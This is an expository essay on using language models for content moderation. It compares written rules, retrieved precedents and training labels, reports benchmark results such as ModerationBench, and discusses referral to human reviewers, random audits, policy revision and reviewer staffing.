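A good overall result may be weak evidence that the system applies a particular clause correctly. If only ten of the 1,000 posts involve historical violence and the system gets them all right, its error rate on such posts could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such posts, all classified correctly. The team therefore has to collect extra examples for each important exception, which takes up some of the time that policy-as-prompt was supposed to save.

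The result also applies only to the policy and model that the operator tested together. A company that hosts a model may update it or change its hidden instructions, so the operator needs to repeat the test regularly as well as after its own edits. A fixed set of posts still won't include tricks that users invent later, and it can't include a correct answer about the resistance fighter until the policy team has chosen one.

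Testing can't provide the guarantee that Neumann and colleagues find missing, but human review never provided one either. Meta's earlier mix of software and ordinary reviewers got about one removal in ten wrong. An operator choosing between a model and its existing process can learn more by comparing their error rates on the same reference set than by looking for a guarantee.

Neumann and colleagues would object to full delegation even if the model had a lower error rate. They think models should only assist people's decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for removing someone's post.

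## Preferences shown through past decisions

A platform can use the policy team's past decisions to teach the system, as well as to test it with a reference set. Teaching from decisions helps when the team can easily judge a post but struggles to write down the rule it is following.

A platform can show the model precedents, which are past decisions that guide similar new cases. Software turns each decided post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. When a new post arrives, the software finds the decided posts with the closest embeddings and adds them, with their verdicts, to the model's instructions, without changing the model itself. The precedents can accompany the written policy or replace it.

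The other way is to train the model on past decisions, as Meta has done with its reviewers' decisions. The model then no longer needs the decided posts as input, because training has adjusted parameters throughout the model to reflect them.

### One decision, several rules

Suppose the forum had never rewritten its violence rule, and the policy team had simply removed the statue post after seeing that the user admired the assassin for killing a tyrant. The record says "removed" and gives no reason. At least three rules would explain the decision:

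- Rule 1: users may not praise any killing.
- Rule 2: users may not praise the killing of a political leader.
- Rule 3: users may not call for more killers.

They disagree about other posts:

| New post | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She killed a tyrant. What a hero" | Remove | Remove | Allow |
| "He shot the banker who ruined us. We need more like him" | Remove | Allow | Remove |
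| "He shot the banker who ruined us. What a hero" | Remove | Allow | Allow |

Verdicts on the first two posts would distinguish these three rules, although a fourth rule might also fit those verdicts. A one-sentence reason, such as "this calls for more killings", would distinguish the three rules without further cases.

Training on thousands of labels has the same weakness. If every removed post about an assassin both praises the killing of a leader and calls for more killings, a model can learn any of the three rules and still match every label. Extra labels help only if they include posts that the rules would treat differently.

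Courts have a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists the questions of when two cases count as the same and when they count as similar among the subject's main philosophical problems. Judges can at least read the earlier court's reasons. Embeddings measure overall resemblance, so they don't settle whether two cases should count as the same or similar. The closest match to the statue post might be a request for more statues of women, even though the two posts differ in the respect that matters for the decision.

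### Choosing which precedents apply

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, separate finding similar cases from deciding whether they apply. Their process has three steps:

1. Software retrieves the past cases with the closest embeddings, 15 in the main tests.
2. A person or a language model marks each one as a precedent, if the circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, or as inapplicable, if an important circumstance differs.
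3. Software works out the verdict from the decisions in the selected precedents.

Whoever does the second step only compares cases. The precedents are binding, because the verdict has to come from them.

Chen and Zhang tested how well precedents reproduce a group's own past decisions, using comments from three Reddit communities and toxicity ratings from two groups of people, those who had been targets of toxic comments and those who had only seen them. Precedents raised accuracy over written guidelines in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people made the comparisons and by 21 to 33 points when a language model did. Neither gain was statistically significant in the fifth, a Reddit community where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators were lenient about ambiguous posts, which left less for precedents to clarify.

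The comparison somewhat favors precedents, because a group's past ratings reflect how its views differ from those of other groups, which general guidelines on toxicity can't describe. The gain from precedents is probably smaller for an operator with a more specific written policy.

Requiring participants to follow the precedents made a large difference. Participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the same 15 cases, and in the four successful groups these were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. People may return to their own view after reading precedents. The pattern reversed in the fifth group, where participants' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines. Chen and Zhang couldn't run this comparison on the language model because the precedents wouldn't all fit in its input.

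The number of retrieved precedents mattered less. Accuracy usually stopped improving between three and ten precedents, but it was unpredictable with only one or three.

The second step could also help with referral. If the model marks all 15 cases as inapplicable, the policy team has probably never decided the question. If the selected precedents contradict each other, the team has decided the question inconsistently.

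### ModerationBench

A simpler arrangement is to put examples in the prompt and let the model decide freely. Majumdar and colleagues compared this with written rules using ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 Bluesky posts that they published in September 2026. It contains four sets of 1,000:

- Random posts, drawn evenly from March to December 2025.
- Moderated posts, which carried one of nine Bluesky labels, such as "rude", "threat" or "porn", in equal numbers.
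- Near-moderated posts, which carried no label but closely resembled the moderated ones.
- Safe posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and government bodies.

Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They found violations in 2.7% of the random posts, 83.7% of the moderated posts, 34.6% of the near-moderated posts and none of the safe ones. A violation here means the post needed a label. Bluesky allows some of this material, including consensual adult content, if it is labelled.

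No professional moderators took part, so the answers are the two researchers' reading of the policy, and Bluesky's policy team might read it differently. The researchers initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they eventually counted as violations. If Bluesky's staff had reviewed the posts that the platform appears to have missed, they might have left some of them alone.

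The models received either the full written policy or short label definitions with about ten past Bluesky decisions for each label and ten safe posts. The published rates for the random posts all fit a test set with 24 violations, so the results can be turned back into counts:

| System | Guidance | Violations caught, of 24 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Rules | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
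| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Rules | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Rules | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

The best result with rules and the best with examples differ by one false alarm. Both are much better than Bluesky's system, which raised no false alarms but caught only three violations. But the sample has so few violations that the true share Gemini would catch could be anywhere from about 45% to 85%.

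The other two models had similar F1 scores with and without examples, but their behaviour changed considerably. With examples, GPT-5.6 Terra caught seven more violations and raised 25 more false alarms. That trade-off is worthwhile only if the operator considers a missed violation at least 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For Gemma 4, the threshold is about 4.3 times.

The other sets are less useful for judging Bluesky's system. It scored zero on the near-moderated posts because that set includes only posts it hadn't labelled. On the moderated posts, every model in the table scored between 0.91 and 0.93, but flagging every post would score 0.91. The near-moderated posts are a better test of the models. Gemini scored 0.83 on them with rules and 0.84 with examples.

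#### Which examples and which rules

Majumdar and colleagues compared three sets of examples: randomly chosen posts, the most typical posts for each label, and the posts most similar to the one under review. The typical examples worked best, and the results above use them. The similar ones, which come closest to precedents, worked worst. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples and 28.7% with similar ones, and wrongly applied "rude" labels rose from 523 to 1,247.

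The researchers' method of choosing similar examples may explain this. For each post, they gave the model the ten closest posts under every label, so a harmless joke came with ten similar posts that Bluesky had labelled rude. The safe examples came from organisations' accounts, which presumably post few jokes of that kind. An operator that retrieves past decisions as examples should include posts its team examined and decided to leave up.

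The scoring also disadvantaged the examples, because they were Bluesky's decisions and the correct answers came from the researchers, who disagreed with Bluesky on about one in six of the moderated posts.

Among the written instructions, detailed rules helped most. Adding them roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. These gains are compatible with the finding that 95–96% of decisions stayed the same however much policy the model received. For example, if a model flags 60 of 1,000 posts and detailed rules reduce that to 30, only 3% of its decisions have changed, and nearly all of those changes may be prevented false alarms.

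Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers wrote the detailed rules themselves, with help from a language model. They worked mainly from the documentation of Hive, the company whose image classifier Bluesky uses. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of detailed rules than for the value of Bluesky's actual rules.

Using examples also took more time and money than using rules, because each request included many posts with images. Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long, Gemini cost 2.7 times as much, and GPT-5.6 Terra cost 32 times as much. With the full written policy, the whole benchmark had cost about $41 for Gemini and $63 for GPT-5.6 Terra. If the multiples are relative to those runs, the cost per post rose from about 1 cent to 3 cents for Gemini and from under 2 cents to about 50 cents for GPT-5.6 Terra.

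#### What models cite when they disagree

The researchers also asked models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their verdicts on the posts. The policy had 177 rules, and 40% of them were cited by neither Gemma 4 nor Qwen3.5, another open model. When the two models chose the same label, they tended to cite the same rules most often (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order). The correlation fell to 0.58 when they chose different labels.

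In many of these disputes, Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 left it unlabelled and cited an exception, such as the one for crude language that isn't an attack on anybody. Like other explanations from models, these quotations may not show what caused the disagreement, but the policy team can use them to find which parts of the policy to examine. If one model keeps citing a definition and the other its exception, the team can decide a few of those posts and add them, with its reasons, as precedents.

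### Rules, precedents and permitted answers

Examples can change a model's verdicts by showing it how the policy team thinks, but also by suggesting that violations are common or by reducing the number of rules the model considers. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tried to separate these effects by testing two System One models, Jev and Laya. These models read ordinary text and return a choice or a score with a probability, without a written explanation.

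The model had to name the rule that a post broke or answer that it broke none. In the main comparison, the written rules and the list of permitted answers stayed the same, and only the five most similar past cases were added or left out. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers:

| Test | Jev, rules | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
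| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Wider Reddit test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Precedents added 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points for Jev. Laya gained little on Reddit, and its larger gain on Facebook's policy started from a very low base. These scores are modest. Half of the Reddit comments broke no rule, so always answering "no rules broken" would score 50% on both Reddit tests.

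That baseline also shows why the list of permitted answers matters. In another version, Jev was given only precedents and could name only the rules that appeared in them. Its overall score on the wider Reddit test was 58.3%, up from 53.6% with the full list, but the share of violations for which it named the right rule fell from 43.9% to 26.5%. With fewer rules to choose from, it answered "no rules broken" more often, and that answer was correct half the time. An operator that compared only the overall scores might choose the version that misses more violations.

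On Facebook's policy, Mazzoni and Failla also replaced the names of the rules in the precedents with arbitrary codes. Jev scored 52.5% with the codes and 50.9% with the names, so it could evidently match new posts to old decisions without knowing the rule's name. This is useful if the team can't put its preference into words, but it also means a good score doesn't show that the model has understood the rule.

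Precedents sometimes changed how often a model flagged posts without making it better at distinguishing offensive posts from inoffensive ones. On a collection of tweets, precedents raised the share that Laya called offensive from 34% to 74%, and Laya's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 52.9%. Jev's accuracy in the same comparison rose from 69.7% to 74.0%.

Mazzoni and Failla also used ModerationBench, but with captions in place of images. Precedents improved Jev's F1 from 0.73 to 0.79, whereas Majumdar and colleagues had found no such benefit over rules for the best models. The comparisons differed, because Jev had no written policy in either condition. Jev's precedents also came from the benchmark itself, so the same researchers had decided both the examples and the correct answers. Because the safe posts all came from organisations, a post's nearest neighbours may also have partly revealed which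 set it belonged to.

#### When confidence was useful

Jev returns a confidence score with each choice. The researchers checked what would happen if an operator accepted only answers with confidence of at least 0.8 and sent the rest to people. All the results below come from versions with precedents:

| Test and model | Accuracy on all answers | Share accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
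| ModerationBench, Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Six large Reddit communities, Jev | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Wider Reddit test set, Jev | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| ModerationBench, Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |

Of every 1,000 ModerationBench posts, Jev would decide 719 alone and get about 41 of them wrong. The other 281 would go to human reviewers and include about 92 of Jev's mistakes, more than two-thirds of the total.

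On the wider Reddit test, Jev's confidence still helped find mistakes, but nearly a third of the accepted answers were wrong. Jev was overconfident there, so an operator would need to raise the threshold or leave the task to people. Laya's accepted answers on ModerationBench were slightly less accurate than its answers overall, so choosing posts for review at random would have worked about as well.

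### Labelling compared with writing

The policy team's time also matters. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each participant labelled 100 comments as a test set, then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools. One learned from labelled comments, one applied keyword rules, and one relied on written instructions for a 2023 version of GPT-4.

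Written instructions worked best, with an F1 that was on average 0.14 higher than with labelling and 0.11 higher than with keyword rules, mainly because they caught more of the comments participants wanted to remove. Participants usually came close to their best F1 within five minutes and improved little after that. They tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing existing ones, which they found harder. A policy team may have the same trouble with exceptions.

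Participants found labelling less demanding and less frustrating, particularly when they had a feeling about a comment but no rule. It suited them less when they knew exactly what they wanted; one participant couldn't find enough calls to violence to label. When the finished filter made mistakes, participants couldn't tell which labels had caused them.

Many participants ended up combining the methods by pasting comments into their instructions as examples. One complained that the model still failed to remove a comment they had pasted in.

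The labelling tool used a much simpler model than GPT-4, and 15 minutes is a short time to collect training data, so the study probably understates how well labels would work for a company that has thousands of them. The study is better evidence about the work involved. A policy team could start by labelling posts it has strong feelings about, then look for a rule that explains the labels and write it down.

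### Correcting and withdrawing a decision

Precedents and training labels differ most when a past decision turns out to be wrong:

| Task | Retrieved precedents | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Staff can read the cases shown with each verdict | Staff can read the labels but usually can't trace a verdict to particular ones |
| Correct | Staff change the stored verdict, which applies from the next post | Staff change the label and engineers retrain the model |
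| Withdraw | Staff delete the entry | Engineers retrain without the label, which may change other verdicts |

Gomez and colleagues showed experimentally that versions of a classifier can disagree even when they learn from identical data. Retraining to remove one bad label may therefore change verdicts on many unrelated posts.

Editing the written policy may not undo what a model has learned. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta had trained on its own fixed categories of harm. Replacing those categories with Bluesky's policy raised the model's F1 on random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, but the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

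Precedents are easier to inspect, but if the model doesn't have to follow them, the list of retrieved cases shows only what was in its input. Those cases may not have affected the decision. Chen and Zhang's binding version gives a clearer record because the verdict follows from the cases the model selected.

The ability to delete a past decision is of little use if nobody uses it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing that resembled the crest of Colombia's national police and showed officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer at Meta mistakenly added the image to a bank of prohibited material, and hash-matching software then removed copies across the platform. In January 2022 it removed a copy that a user had posted 16 months earlier and only three people had viewed. When the user appealed, Meta mistakenly upheld the removal under a different policy.

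Other users appealed too. In 210 of the 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, Meta's reviewers decided it was allowed, but the software kept following the original entry. The appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team, but a month later the image was still in the bank. Meta took action only after the Board chose the case. The total number of removals is not public because Meta didn't let the Board publish it.

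Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers have to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. That safeguard evidently failed here, and two people can easily misread a political cartoon in the same way.

A hash bank applies a past decision only to copies of the same image. A wrong precedent could also affect other cartoons that criticise the police. A wrong training label could do the same, and no one could fix it by deleting a single entry. However, one label among thousands has less influence than one of five precedents in a prompt.

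Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, that it expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total, and sends the content for another review. Staff can then move the image to an "ignore" bank, which stops the software from removing it again. Meta declined to publish error rates for each policy's banks, arguing that they would be misleading if viewed apart from the rest of the enforcement system.

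An operator could use the same kind of circuit breaker for precedents by suspending any that are repeatedly used in verdicts that are later overturned. But appeals won't catch every outdated precedent. If the forum decided to allow praise of historical assassins, its old decision on the statue post would contradict the new rule, and the model might receive both in the same prompt. The team can avoid this by storing the reason and policy version with each decision and, when a rule changes, reviewing every precedent that relied on it.

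## How referrals can become fewer

Storing a decision with its reason should also save the policy team from deciding the same question again. The forum's rewritten violence policy left open whether a resistance fighter who shot an occupying officer counts as a soldier. Until the team decides, the system should refer every post that raises the question.

### One question through the cycle

A user posts a portrait of the fighter with the caption "She shot the colonel. What a hero". The system has the facts, but the policy exempts fighting by soldiers without defining a soldier, so the system answers POLICY and refers the post. The cycle then runs as follows:

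1. The policy team allows the post and records its reason, which is that she attacked an enemy soldier during a war, as a soldier would have done.
2. Software groups the post with other referrals that have similar embeddings and finds about 150 a day. Staff read a sample and take out any that the reason doesn't fit, such as praise for a bomb in a café.
3. The team adds a sentence to its definition of violence, exempting attacks on occupying soldiers by members of a resistance group. It also stores a few of the posts as precedents.
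4. Engineers run the old and new policies on the reference set, to which the team has added some of the grouped posts. The team reads every post whose verdict changes.
5. If the new verdicts are right, the system starts deciding these posts itself, and people see only an occasional sample.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early version of this cycle. Policy experts label a small set of posts, and GPT-4 labels the same posts from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for unclear wording in the policy and rewrite it. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI said the method cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours, and that an operator could then train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels.

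That figure measures the speed of revision. OpenAI's post gave no error rates or numbers of referrals, so it is weak evidence that faster revision leads to better decisions on a live platform. Unlike the forum, which starts from referrals, OpenAI's experts looked for disagreements on posts they had chosen themselves. This can expose a confident mistake but not a question that nobody thought to include. Referrals can bring up such a question, but they miss mistakes that the system makes confidently.

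Chakrabarti and colleagues used a more exact stopping point when they prepared the training data for CoPE. They had a language model paraphrase each policy, labelled the same posts under both versions with an AI tool, and read only the posts whose labels differed. They clarified the original policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. This saves experts from reading obvious cases, but if the tool mislabels a post in the same way under both versions, the labels match and nobody reads the post.

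### How operators revise policies now

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that samples viewed posts every day and has a language model label them. When widely viewed violations keep turning up in the samples, policy experts work out why. If the policy is unclear, they clarify it and update the model's instructions. New kinds of threats go to the enforcement and monitoring staff, and false detections go into the reference set.

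This process can find questions that the enforcement system fails to recognise. It isn't a referral system, because its labels only measure how common violations are and never cause a removal. New wording also has to pass a test on posts that experts have labelled. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes these experts as the best source of labels but costly and limited in capacity, which is a good reason to give them the recurring problems first.

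*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on precedents, built by researchers at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. Each stored case votes on a new post only if the post's similarity to it meets that case's own threshold. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person. Adding one decided case can therefore prevent later referrals without any change to the model or its instructions. Lu and colleagues advise against storing many near-identical cases, because a mistake repeated across them could outvote all the other cases. The forum should therefore store only a few of its 150 posts about resistance fighters.

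Roblox, the gaming platform, uses reviewers' decisions to retrain its models and update its detection logic, according to PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time*. Retraining can also reduce referrals, but if reviewers don't give reasons for their decisions, the model has to infer which rule they applied.

### How far clearer rules can reduce the total

Consider a platform whose system makes one million decisions a day and refers 2% of them, or 20,000. The figures below are invented, but they show which referrals each remedy can affect:

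| Cause of referral | Now | With clearer rules | With other remedies too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts are missing | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Rules are silent, vague or in conflict | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The model is unstable although the rule is clear | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Policy staff disagree about values | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Events or language are new | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
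| Total | 20,000 | 14,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of all decisions | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

Clearer rules cut referrals by 30% here. Even if they closed every policy gap, 12,000 referrals a day would remain. The other remedies are mostly engineering work, such as showing the model the comment thread or replacing the model with a more consistent one.

The table assumes that rulings settle three-quarters of the policy gaps, because a few questions usually account for most of the cases. Suppose the 8,000 posts raise 500 different questions, and the 40 most common account for 6,000 posts, or 150 each. At $0.50 a review, a ruling on one of those 40 saves $75 a day, so a $200 policy meeting pays for itself in three days. Each of the other 460 questions comes up about four times a day, so a ruling on one takes about three months to pay for itself, and by then users may be posting about something else.

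Majumdar and colleagues report real figures from the labelling of ModerationBench. The two main labellers settled 21 of their 31 disagreements about the random posts by discussion, which also led to clearer guidelines, and a third person decided the other 10. The 68% they settled is close to the table's assumption. But when the same two people applied the clearer guidelines to the harder sets, they disagreed about 120 of the near-moderated posts and 163 of the moderated ones, mostly over rudeness, intolerance or threats. The researchers sent all of these disagreements to the third person without clarifying the guidelines further, so nobody knows how many a better rule would have settled.

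Some of the remaining 9,000 referrals depend on facts that may never be available to the system, such as whether two users are friends who insult each other for fun. Others involve disputes about values. The head of policy can end these disputes with a ruling, but the operator may prefer to have people decide each case while the staff are still divided.

New events are harder to prepare for. A model can apply a new rule about yesterday's event as soon as somebody writes it, but somebody still has to decide what the rule should be. Neumann and colleagues also conclude that people have to stay involved, but they overstate the limits of models when they argue that AI "can only look backward" because it judges posts by past language.

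New topics also limit how far the total can fall. Suppose policy gaps and new events together cause 10,000 referrals a day. Each week the team's rulings settle a quarter of them, and new topics add another 1,000 a day. Referrals fall to about 5,900 a day after four weeks and 4,300 after ten. They then level off at 4,000, because a quarter of 4,000 is the same 1,000 that new topics add. To get below that, the team has to settle questions faster.

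### Reducing rulings to general rules

Models make more mistakes when they have more rules to check, so the team has to combine some of its forty rulings. Suppose it has allowed praise for a slave who killed an overseer, a hostage who killed a kidnapper and a prisoner who killed a concentration-camp guard. A general rule might allow praise for violence against oppressors, but this would also allow praise for the assassin who killed a tyrant, which the forum bans. The team could instead allow praise for captives who attack the people holding them. That would keep the ban on praising the assassin, but it would also allow praise for a convicted murderer who kills a prison officer. This rule leaves out the fact that nobody had a right to hold the captives, which mattered in all three rulings.

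*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) describes Policy Projector, a tool that makes this reduction in two steps. The user groups similar cases under a concept with a short definition, such as "graphic violence", and then writes if-then rules that combine concepts. Twelve AI safety staff at Apple tried it on 400 messages and an AI model's summaries of them. In hour-long sessions, they wrote 24 rules for what the summaries could contain.

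Five of the 24 were exceptions. Three allowed something the staff would normally block, and two blocked something they would normally allow. One participant also wrote a rule to keep threats in the summaries, with a warning, because the recipient might be in danger. A general ban on violent content would have hidden the threats.

Software can suggest concepts, but it misses some. Lam and colleagues removed 8 of 18 categories from a labelled collection and checked whether the tool could find them again. It recovered 40% of them in one run and 72.5% over three. A concept can also match cases it shouldn't. When the tool searched for cases matching ten of the participants' concepts, one of the researchers judged only 67% of its matches correct. If a forum attached a rule to a concept like that, about a third of the posts the rule affected would be incorrect matches. The classifier was GPT-4o-mini,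 and a current model would probably do better.

*CHAIRO* (2026) trains a model to write moderation rules from what similar cases have in common. This could save drafting time, but several rules can fit the same cases, so the policy team would still have to choose among them.

#### Checking whether the wording or the decision is in dispute

In *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), users vote on whether a case should be allowed, regardless of the current policy, and separately record whether the policy as written would allow it. People often confuse these two questions when they argue about a rule. If most people want to ban a case that the policy allows, the system suggests editing the policy. If most are unsure about the case, they need to discuss it before anybody changes the wording.

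In a test of this, 68 students in two university classes wrote rules for using AI in their coursework. About half used the full system, while the rest could write and discuss policies but had no tools for working with cases. With the full system, 22 of 30 policies won majority support, compared with 14 of 50 without it. The full system also included AI assistants, so the attention to cases may not explain the whole difference.

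The policies with more support weren't clearly better. Students from outside the classes rated both sets about equally. One instructor found that the policies written with PolicyCraft captured important nuances but overlapped, and both instructors had to combine and generalise them afterwards. A policy team that writes one rule per ruling will probably have to do the same.

#### Exceptions that undo old decisions

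The forum's exception for resistance groups fixes how 150 posts a day are handled, but it may also alter decisions that nobody wanted to change. Suppose the reference set includes a post praising a militant group that currently attacks soldiers and calls them occupiers. The new policy allows this post, which the old one removed. The team could limit the exception to wars that have ended, but it would then have to run the test again.

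PolicyCraft includes a similar check. Users who edit a policy must review what the new wording means for each case attached to it. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool that lets people explore examples similar to a failure and add to their tests while they rewrite a moderation prompt. Both methods work only for cases that someone has thought to attach or generate.

Repeated revision against a small set of examples can also fix one kind of error while creating others. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a model revised guidelines for marking disease names in ten medical texts. Four rounds of revision mainly corrected one type of name that the model had been missing or misclassifying, and the paper warns that such revision can still produce new errors. A policy team should therefore set aside some labelled posts for testing and never use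 them to rewrite a rule.

In a study by Lu and colleagues, four new exemption rules changed the correct label for 10,000 of 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. After the researchers updated their library of 40,000 precedents, average precision fell slightly, from 84.6% to 82.9%. A language model that kept using the old precedents fell from about 65% to 54%.

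Old precedents probably don't explain all of that fall. A model that had only the written policy also lost about four points, so the new rules may have been harder to apply. The update required no training, but if the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 precedents needed new labels.

### Cases that nobody reviews

A fall in referrals can also hide mistakes. Suppose an update makes a model more confident without changing any of its verdicts. Before the update, the system refers 20,000 posts a day, and the model's verdict is wrong on 8,000 of them. Afterwards it refers 10,000, and the model's verdict is wrong on 3,000. The other 5,000 wrong verdicts now take effect every day without anybody checking them, even though the model's verdicts match the reviewers' on 70% of referred posts, up from 60%.

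Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) discusses it in bail and lending, where people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if the applicant takes one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that referring cases according to a model's confidence doesn't reliably solve the problem, because nobody can measure accuracy on the cases without labels.

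*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two assumptions that make statistical correction possible. Among cases that look alike in the records, the choice of which to label must be unrelated to the right answer, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. A confidence threshold violates the second assumption because posts above it never reach a reviewer. User reports can violate the first because users may have seen something that isn't in the records.

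Random audits satisfy both conditions by design. In the example of one million decisions, auditing 1,000 posts a day at $0.50 each would cost $500, while reducing referrals from 20,000 to 9,000 would save $5,500. The policy team can check only a fraction of those audits itself. PPC Land, a marketing news site, says in an article about Meta's research that expert reviewers produce several hundred labels a week. If each expert labels 350 posts a week, auditing 1,000 posts a day would take 20 experts, and auditing 100 would take two.

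Pinterest chooses posts to audit in proportion to their views and estimated risk, then corrects for this uneven selection when it calculates the results. Dobi and colleagues report that including risk raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with choosing by views alone. Pinterest typically uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, which lets it detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5%.

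Pinterest can afford this because a language model does most of the labelling, at less than a tenth of what people would cost. But violations are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms distorts the result. Pinterest therefore sends a random part of the sample to people as well.

### Criteria that change

A system that follows the team's past decisions perfectly may still be following views the team no longer holds. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners develop criteria and grade a language model's attempts to find well-known people and organisations in tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift.

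Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking the answer was bad.

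This was a small study of a different task, and a policy team with written rules may change its mind less often. But the participant who graded for consistency shows how a reference set can hide a change of view. If staff look up the old answer before deciding a new case, their decisions and the system's will keep matching the reference set.

The remedy is to decide old cases again after the criteria change, without showing staff the earlier answers. Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* gives an idea of the work involved. Vys, which develops child-safety measures, labelled more than 1,100 posts about self-harm under two policies, one for users aged 13 to 15 and one for those aged 13 to 17. Some categories stayed the same under the second policy, while others moved by one or two steps on a four-step scale, so staff had to reconsider each one instead of making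 them all one step more lenient. Relabelling 1,100 posts at 350 a week would take an expert about three weeks.

An operator can spread this work out by giving each precedent an expiry date. When a precedent expires, the system refers the next post that depends on it, and the team either renews the decision or changes it. With 2,000 precedents that each last a year, about 38 would expire every week, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about six and a half hours. Expiry dates increase referrals slightly, and most of the extra reviews will confirm the old answer. The operator could set longer periods for stable subjects, such as spam, and shorter ones for slang or a current war.

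Precedents should be reviewed after every rule change, with an expiry date only as a backstop. Meta's software kept removing the police cartoon after 210 successful appeals, and that error also needed correcting much sooner than an annual review would have allowed.

### Reviewers out of practice

When the system takes over a class of cases, people stop judging those cases. New staff may never learn how to, and experienced staff may forget what an ordinary case looks like because they see only the difficult ones. No study seems to have directly examined whether moderators lose skill this way, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The consultancy PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* predicts that human decisions will become less frequent but far more consequential, which would make any loss of skill more harmful.

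The loss of capacity is easier to calculate. If a reviewer handles 500 posts a day, 20,000 daily referrals require 40 reviewers and 9,000 require 18. Suppose the operator cuts its staff to 18, and a faulty update then forces it to refer 20,000 posts a day again. Each day, 11,000 posts would go unreviewed. According to PPC Land, training expert reviewers takes about two months. If the replacements needed that long, about 660,000 posts would be waiting by the time they were ready.

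Reviewers can keep in practice by judging settled cases mixed into their normal queue, without knowing which ones they are. If each of 18 reviewers judges 25 a day, this costs $225 a day at the usual price. Their answers also show whether they still apply the rules as the policy team intends. The random audits would give each reviewer further practice on about 55 ordinary posts a day, but reviewers have to decide before they see the system's verdict, or they may learn to agree with it.

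Practice won't replace the 22 reviewers who left, so the operator needs spare staff, a contractor that can supply trained people quickly, or a plan for which posts can wait. Each of these reduces the savings from fewer referrals.

### When to stop referring a class of cases

A trial provides better evidence than a fall in referrals. For a class such as praise for resistance fighters, the system records its verdict on each new post, while people continue to make the decision without seeing that verdict. Two members of the policy team should separately judge a sample of the posts. If they often disagree, the new rule hasn't settled the question, and a high score for the system would mean little.

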